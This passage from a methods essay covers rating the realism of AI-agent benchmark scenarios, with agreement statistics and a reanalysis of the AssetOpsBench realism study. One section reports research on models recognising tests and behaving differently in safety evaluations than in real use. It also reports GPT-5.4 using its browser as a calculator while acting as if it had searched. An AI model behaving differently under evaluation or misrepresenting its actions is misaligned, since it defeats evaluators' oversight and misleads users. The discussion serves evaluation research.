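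*Developing measures to assess constructs from the Inner Setting domain* shows both effects in real data. Staff described their clinics on seven scales. r_WG(J), the version of the index for several questions, ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 with a uniform baseline but from 0.53 to 0.76 with a slightly skewed one. On one scale, about effort in the clinic's culture, agreement was at least 0.70 even with the skewed baseline, yet ICC(1) was negative because answers were similar across clinics as well as within them.

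No one knows how careless practitioners would score a scenario, so there is no correct baseline. A builder can report r_WG with two baselines or use a simpler measure that doesn't need one. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) reviews such measures, including the average deviation, which is the average distance of the ratings from their mean. It is 0.32 points for S1 and 0.72 for S8.

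### The content validity index

Health researchers ask a panel of experts to rate the relevance of each question in a new questionnaire from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). They then report a standard measure, the item-level content validity index (I-CVI), which is the share of experts who give the question a 3 or a 4. Lynn, and later Polit and Beck, set out the usual cut-offs, which require an I-CVI of at least 0.78, or 1.00 if the panel is very small.

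Published accounts differ on what counts as a very small panel. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Feeling Safe During Surgery Scale* applies the 0.78 cutoff to panels of five or more, while *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, on an assessment for people with dementia, applies it to panels of more than five. The example table has exactly five raters. S5 and S6 have an index of 0.80, so they pass under the first rule but might fail under the second, if a panel of five has to be unanimous.

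There are two versions for a whole scale, or here a whole benchmark. S-CVI/Ave is the average of the item values, and 0.90 counts as excellent. In the example table it is 0.825, the share of all ratings that were "realistic". S-CVI/UA is the share of items that every expert approved, which is 0.50 in the table. S-CVI/UA tends to fall as the panel grows. If each expert approved each scenario with a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.59 with five experts and 0.35 with ten, while S-CVI/Ave would stay at 0.90.

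Some researchers also correct the I-CVI for chance with a "modified kappa", which assumes that experts who guess would approve half the time. In *Psychometric properties of the Korean version*, a study of a health questionnaire, seven of ten experts approved certain items, giving an I-CVI of 0.70. If all ten had guessed, the probability of exactly seven approvals would be 0.117, so the modified kappa is (0.70 − 0.117) / (1 − 0.117) = 0.66. For a given number of experts, the I-CVI determines the modified kappa, so the correction adds no information about the item.

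In the same study, eight of the 33 items fell below 0.78, including one that only half the experts approved. The researchers kept all 33, citing a different standard under which only values below 0.50 are unacceptable. Because cut-offs can vary this much, a builder should choose one before seeing the ratings.

For a realism panel, the I-CVI's great advantage is that anyone can understand it. But it treats a 2 and a 3 as the same, so S1 and S4 both get 1.00. Despite its name, it also doesn't measure content validity in the sense of coverage.

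### Keeping, revising or dropping a scenario

*Development and content validity of a questionnaire to assess knowledge about delirium* describes how to apply Polit and Beck's cut-off. Researchers keep items that score 0.78 or above, use the experts' comments to revise those slightly below, and discard those clearly below. They can also reword an item that passed if the comments show that it was hard to understand. The rule gives no figure for "clearly below", but a benchmark builder with ratings on a scale can use the standard error to set one.

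Suppose the builder wants scenarios with an average rating of at least 2. With a standard error of 0.28, a scenario is clearly above that threshold if its average is 2.28 or higher, and clearly below it if its average is under 1.72.

| Mean rating | Comments name no fault | Comments name a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.28 or more | Keep | Fix the fault and keep |
| 1.72 to 2.28 | Collect more ratings | Revise and have the panel rate it again |
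| Below 1.72 | Drop | Revise if the fault is easy to fix, otherwise drop |

S1 and S2 stay. S3 to S6 fall in the middle, where the comments matter most. S5 and S6 each got a 1, and the explanations from C and E might suggest a quick fix. S7 and S8 should go unless the comments point to a small error, such as a wrong unit.

The comments can also give a reason to keep a scenario. If B's comment shows that S8 is routine at B's site, the other four may simply lack that equipment, and the builder should ask more people who have it. Most practitioners have never met a rare emergency, so they may rate it low too. A builder who followed the means alone would gradually remove unusual situations from the benchmark.

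The width of the middle band is a choice. If it extends one standard error on each side of 2, a scenario whose true average is exactly 2 would land in the top row about 16% of the time. Two standard errors would cut this to about 2% but leave six of the eight scenarios in the example table undecided. Adding raters is the better solution. With 25 raters, one standard error is 0.12, so the band runs from 1.88 to 2.12.

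Answer options can let raters say directly what they want done with an item. In *Design and psychometric properties of the Persian knowledge, attitude, and practice*, on a questionnaire about microplastics, a 2 meant that an item needed major revision and a 3 that it needed minor revision. The drawback for a realism panel is that a badly written scenario may need major revision even though the situation it describes is realistic.

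After selection, the old averages are too high for the surviving scenarios, because some passed on lucky ratings. Reliability does help to estimate the level here. The best guess for a scenario's true average starts at the grand mean and moves toward the scenario's own mean by a fraction of the distance equal to ICC(2). For S1 this gives 2.175 + 0.63 × (2.8 − 2.175) = 2.57 instead of 2.8, and for S8 it gives 1.81 instead of 1.6.

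A builder should therefore publish figures from new ratings of the final scenarios. For CoworkerBench, a quality-control team reviewed the tasks after the researchers had fixed the problems that the first reviewers raised. The team found the tasks realistic in 105 of 108 reviews (97%), compared with 90% in the first round. The fixes may explain the increase, but different people did the second review, and they may have been more lenient.

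### From the sample to the benchmark

Large benchmarks usually have ratings for only a sample of their scenarios. Suppose a builder draws 25 at random and all of them pass. If a share p of the benchmark were unrealistic, the probability of drawing 25 good scenarios would be (1 − p)²⁵. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest share that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113

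So about 11% of the scenarios that nobody rated could still be unrealistic. In a benchmark of 100 with 25 rated, that means up to nine of the other 75.

| Scenarios sampled | Upper limit if all pass | Upper limit if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

Adding raters makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't lower these limits, because the sample is still only 25 scenarios. Unreliable verdicts raise the limits. If the panel rates one in five of the unrealistic scenarios as realistic, the 11% limit becomes 14%.

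The limits apply to the benchmark as a whole and can be far higher for its parts. If two scenarios sampled from a small category both pass, that result is still compatible with 78% of the category being unrealistic. No limit can be calculated for a sample that the builder picked by hand, because the calculation depends on random sampling.

When a builder rewrites the sampled scenarios that failed, only those scenarios improve. The estimate for the unrated scenarios therefore has to use the ratings from before the repairs.

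### What practitioners cannot see

Agents' scores on a benchmark may not predict how they perform at work, even if every scenario in it looks realistic. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, suggest that unrealistic test scenarios explain part of the gap between results in the laboratory and results in use. This is plausible, but they don't measure how large that part is, and other causes are easy to find.

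Realism ratings can miss faults in a benchmark's scoring. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A travel agent might well have found those tasks realistic, because the fault was in the rule for passing.

Another is the mix of scenarios. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways of forecasting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new OpenAI model. The first used prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. No panel could fault the realism of these prompts, since users had sent them. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The second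 method drew ordinary conversations at random and had the new model write the next reply. It was right 92% of the time on the same types of misbehaviour. Practitioners who rate one scenario at a time can't detect that a set of real prompts is unrepresentative, as the first method's was.

The random conversations also had a weakness that readers couldn't have seen. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the forecast error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

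To find out whether a benchmark predicts performance at work, a builder has to compare its scores with results at work. If several agents are in use, the builder can check whether they rank in the same order on both. With enough scenarios, the builder could also test the realism ratings by checking whether scores on the half that practitioners rated more realistic predict the results better than scores on the other half. Results are hard to get in some jobs. Choong and colleagues give the example of banks' reports on suspicious transactions, which are difficult to link to what law enforcement later achieves.

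A scenario that looks realistic to a practitioner may still not look realistic to the model under test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Much of this came from formatting cues, such as a request for a file called "solution.py", that a practitioner might not think worth mentioning. Better files and tools can remove only some of the cues. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute says the task itself may reveal that a scenario is a test, because models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes jobs that evaluators want to study. It is less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety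 and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed its success rate substantially.

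## The AssetOpsBench realism study, recalculated

The four statistics reported for AssetOpsBench are enough to reconstruct the main features of the underlying ratings, but they are consistent with two very different tables of ratings. The panel's average ratings separate the more realistic scenarios from the less realistic ones very well in one table and hardly at all in the other.

### What the study did

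AssetOpsBench tests agents on the upkeep of four chillers and two air-handling units in data centres. Patel and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, spent 18 months writing its 141 public scenarios with reliability engineers. Ninety-nine need a single specialized agent, such as one that reads sensors or one that searches past work orders. The other 42 need several agents to work together.

In the realism study, engineers and data scientists used an online form to rate 25 of the scenarios on a three-point scale. Cronbach's alpha was 0.887, ICC(1) was 0.233, ICC(2) was 0.882 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.209. The paper attributes the low ICC(1) and kappa to considerable variation among individual participants, and the high alpha and ICC(2) to the stability of their averages. It treats the result as support for the realism of all 141 scenarios.

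Many noisy ratings can indeed have a stable average. Whether the averages in question are averages of scenarios is harder to establish.

Neither the section on the study nor its appendix gives the number of participants or the mean ratings. The first version of the paper, posted in June 2025, has no realism ratings in its appendix on scenarios, and the front page of the code repository doesn't mention the ratings either. The number of participants therefore has to be inferred from the statistics.

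### How many ratings went into each average

The Spearman–Brown formula links ICC(1), ICC(2) and the number of ratings per average, so any two of them give the third:

k = ICC(2) × (1 − ICC(1)) / (ICC(1) × (1 − ICC(2))) = (0.882 × 0.767) / (0.233 × 0.118) = 24.6

Given the rounding in the published figures, the average could be anywhere from 24.4 to 24.8, but not exactly 25, which would have given an ICC(2) of 0.884. The most likely explanation is that the table had 25 columns and a few blanks. If it also had 25 rows, about ten blanks among its 625 cells would lower the average to 24.6 filled cells per row.

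A k of about 24.6 could mean that about 25 people rated each scenario, or that each participant rated about 25 scenarios. The second reading applies if the table had one row per participant, as a form's raw export usually does. Each row's average would then cover the study's 25 scenarios, minus any that the participant skipped, and the number of participants could be almost anything.

If the rows are scenarios, the statistics rule out a very small panel, because four people and an ICC(1) of 0.233 would give an ICC(2) of only 0.55.

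### Splitting the variance

The published figures also give the shares of variance in the rows, the columns and the residual, if the table was nearly complete and all the statistics came from the same layout. The second assumption is reasonable for alpha and the ICCs. Alpha and ICC(2) match to within 0.005, which would be a coincidence if they came from different layouts. On the same table, they differ only because ICC(2) counts differences between the columns as error.

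The scale of the ratings doesn't matter here, so the mean square between rows, MSB, can be set to 1. The other two mean squares follow from the formulas given earlier:

ICC(2) = 1 − MSW/MSB, so MSW = 1 − 0.882 = 0.118

alpha = 1 − MSE/MSB, so MSE = 1 − 0.887 = 0.113

MSW estimates the column variance plus the residual variance, and MSE estimates the residual variance alone, so the column variance is 0.118 − 0.113 = 0.005. The row variance is (MSB − MSE)/k. If we treat the table as complete, with 25 columns, this is 0.887/25 = 0.035.

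| Source | Estimate | Share | If rows are scenarios | If rows are participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rows | 0.035 | 23% | Differences in realism | Differences in leniency |
| Columns | 0.005 | 3% | Differences in leniency | Differences in realism |
| Residual | 0.113 | 74% | Everything else | Everything else |

The 3% share is the least certain of these because it comes from a small difference between two rounded numbers. Missing ratings add to the uncertainty, since some programs compute alpha only from complete rows but use every rating for an ICC. A range of 2% to 4% is more realistic.

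### If the rows are scenarios

The paper's conclusion that average ratings are stable follows if the rows are scenarios. Differences in realism between scenarios account for 23% of the variance in single ratings, and averaging about 25 ratings per scenario raises the reliability to 0.88. With 25 scenarios, the 95% interval for this reliability is about 0.80 to 0.94, and even the lower end is respectable. A second panel of similar size and background would rank the scenarios in much the same order.

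Differences in leniency between raters would account for only 3% of the variance. That is surprisingly little for a group that mixes engineers with data scientists, but it is possible, especially if the form described each score clearly.

A high ICC(2) in this layout also means that the scenarios really differ in realism. If the ratings had the same overall standard deviation as those in the example table, about 0.73 points, the scenarios' true averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, which is large for a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers could then have reliably identified their least realistic scenarios and revised them.

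### If the rows are participants

If each row is a participant, the 23% reflects differences in leniency, and the alpha of 0.887 shows that the ratings reliably separate generous raters from strict ones. Differences in realism account for only about 3% of the variance.

The next table shows how reliably a panel's averages would rank the scenarios in each case. It assumes that every rater scores every scenario, so leniency doesn't affect the ranking.

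| Raters per scenario | Rows are scenarios | Rows are participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

With ten participants, the reliability of a scenario's average rating would be about 0.3, or between 0.2 and 0.35 given the uncertainty in the 3%. A standard test would probably not detect any difference between the scenarios (F = 1.44, below the roughly 1.57 needed). Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take around 90 participants.

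These statistics would then give no support to the claim that scenario averages are stable. But this wouldn't count against the benchmark itself. If the ratings again had a standard deviation of 0.73 points, the scenarios' true averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.13 points. If the overall mean were also high, nearly all the scenarios would be realistic, as one would hope after 18 months of work with reliability engineers.

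So the layout with the lower reliability could come from the benchmark whose scenarios are more uniformly realistic. For someone choosing a benchmark, the missing mean ratings matter more than any of the four coefficients.

### Why kappa doesn't settle it

Fleiss' kappa also depends on the table's layout, so it isn't an independent check. It measures how often two people give the same scenario the same score if scenarios are in the rows, but how often one person gives two scenarios the same score if participants are in the rows. Transposing the example table lowers kappa from 0.11 to −0.06.

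If kappa was calculated from the same table layout as the ICCs, a kappa of 0.209 is unsurprising beside an ICC(1) of 0.233, whether the scenarios were in the rows or the columns. If someone prepared the data for kappa separately, with scenarios in the rows, the same kappa would be strong evidence that the scenarios differ, because it would be very hard to reconcile with scenarios accounting for only 3% of the variance.

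The small gap between the kappa of 0.209 and the ICC(1) of 0.233 also gives a weak hint about how many rows the data had. If the participants used only two neighbouring scores, such as 2 and 3, kappa and ICC(1) would differ only because the number of rows was limited. Kappa would then be about 0.225 with 25 rows and 0.210 with nine, which is almost exactly the published figure. Nine rows would fit nine participants who each rated 25 scenarios.

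However, there is no evidence that the participants used only two scores. If about 5% of the ratings were in the third category and people barely agreed on which scenarios belonged there, kappa could fall from 0.225 to about 0.209 with 25 rows as well.

### Which layout is more likely

The appendix's wording fits either layout. It mentions "averaged scores per scenario", so the researchers evidently meant to measure scenario averages, but they could still have entered the table into the software either way round. "25 scenario ratings" could mean the ratings of 25 scenarios or the 25 ratings that one person gave.

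A panel of 25 is also feasible. CRMArena-Pro recruited 20 outside professionals, and a company the size of IBM has plenty of engineers and data scientists to ask.

The number of ratings per average almost equals the number of scenarios, which is some evidence that the rows are participants. The numbers have to be this close if that is true, but if the rows are scenarios, the closeness is a coincidence, because the panel could have had 8 people or 40. The usual layout of a form's export also supports reading the rows as participants. But researchers who analyse such data correctly start from the same export, and coincidences of this size are common, so both readings remain open. Nothing published shows that anyone made a mistake.

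The number of participants might be enough to show whether the rows were scenarios or participants. If there were ten participants, no scenario could have had 24.6 ratings, so the rows must have been participants. If there were about 25, the table was nearly square, so its size wouldn't help, but the spread of the scenario averages could be checked instead. With ratings as variable as those in the example table, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.37 points if the published row variance belongs to scenarios, and about 0.18 if it belongs to participants. Anyone with the original form can check this in a few minutes.

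### "Moderate", and the step to 141 scenarios

Patel and colleagues call the ICC(1) of 0.233 moderate. This value would be poor as a reliability and nearly large as an effect size, so "moderate" falls between the two labels and matches neither. Reporting the share of variance would be clearer than any label.

The step from 25 scenarios to all 141 is harder to defend. A similar panel would probably rank another random batch about as reliably, but that doesn't make the scenarios in that batch realistic. Even if all 25 had passed and were a random sample, up to 14 of the remaining 116 could still be unrealistic at 95% confidence.

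A random sample of 25 scenarios would contain only about seven of the 42 that need several agents. These scenarios combine steps from different jobs, such as reading a sensor, forecasting its values and raising a work order. An engineer might find each step realistic but doubt that anyone would ask for them all in one request. Separate results for single-agent and multi-agent scenarios would show whether the multi-agent ones are less realistic.

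The benchmark has also grown beyond the set that the 25 came from. The current paper adds experiments on 162 private scenarios, some about hydraulic systems and metro trains, and the repository is open to outside contributions. In *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write scenarios about power transformers. They say that subject-matter experts wrote the original 141, but that such experts are too slow and scarce to write scenarios for every new type of machine.

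Chethan Kumar and colleagues' program first collects evidence about a machine from research papers and the benchmark's own data. It then writes scenarios and repairs or discards any that break its rules, for example by referring to a sensor that doesn't exist. They evaluate the results with automatic checks, a language model's judgement and trial runs. These methods can catch an impossible temperature or a missing tool, but they give much less direct evidence of whether a transformer engineer would ever make the request. The realism ratings of 25 expert-written scenarios can't supply the missing evidence, because the new scenarios have a different subject and a different author.

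### A reporting checklist

Most of the uncertainty about this study would disappear with a few more sentences in the appendix. A benchmark builder who publishes realism ratings should report:

- **The raters:** how many there were, what jobs they do, how many employers they come from and whether any of them wrote scenarios.
- **The sample:** how many scenarios the panel rated, how many the benchmark contains and how the builder chose them.
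- **The design:** whether every rater scored every scenario, how many ratings each scenario received and how many are missing.
- **The question:** its exact wording and the description of each score.
- **The level:** the mean rating and the share of ratings that count as realistic, with intervals, for the whole sample and for each scenario.
- **The statistics:** the full name of each coefficient, what was in the rows and columns, and whether it describes one rating or an average of how many.
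- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval for each coefficient, and the variances for scenarios, leniency and the residual.
- **The outcome:** which scenarios the builder changed or dropped, and whether the figures come from before or after the changes.

Studies should report the number of ratings per scenario as well as the number of raters, because the two are easy to confuse. In the first version of the AssetOpsBench paper, four experts checked a language model's verdicts on 40 tasks by answering six yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers sent out four forms with ten tasks each and collected 240 answers, which is one answer per question for each task rather than four. It is therefore impossible to calculate agreement between the experts from those data.

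The best supplement to these statistics is the table of ratings, with the raters' names removed, because a reader can calculate every statistic discussed here from it. For 25 scenarios and 25 raters, the table has 625 entries and fits in a small file.

For the example table, a complete report could read as follows. The details about the raters and the benchmark are invented, like the ratings.

Five maintenance engineers from three companies, none of whom had written any scenarios, rated eight scenarios drawn at random from the benchmark's 60. Each engineer rated all eight without seeing the others' scores. They answered the question "How closely does this request resemble one you could receive at work?" with 1 (not realistic), 2 (realistic) or 3 (highly realistic). The mean rating was 2.18 (95% interval 1.7 to 2.6, allowing for variation in both scenarios and raters), and 33 of the 40 ratings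 (82.5%) were 2 or 3. All coefficients come from a table with scenarios in the rows and engineers in the columns. The reliability of one engineer's rating was 0.26 (one-way ICC(1), 95% interval 0 to 0.68), and that of the average of five was 0.63 (one-way ICC(2), 95% interval 0 to 0.92). Cronbach's alpha, which ignores differences in leniency between engineers, was 0.69. Unweighted Fleiss' kappa was 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.09. The estimated variances were 0.146 for scenarios, 0.066 for leniency and 0.321 for the residual. Eight scenarios are too few to show whether the panel's ranking is reliable. Two of them, S7 and S8, averaged 1.6, which is more than one standard error (0.28) below the threshold of 2, and the final benchmark excludes them. All figures describe the scenarios before this exclusion. The appendix contains the full table of ratings and the engineers' comments.
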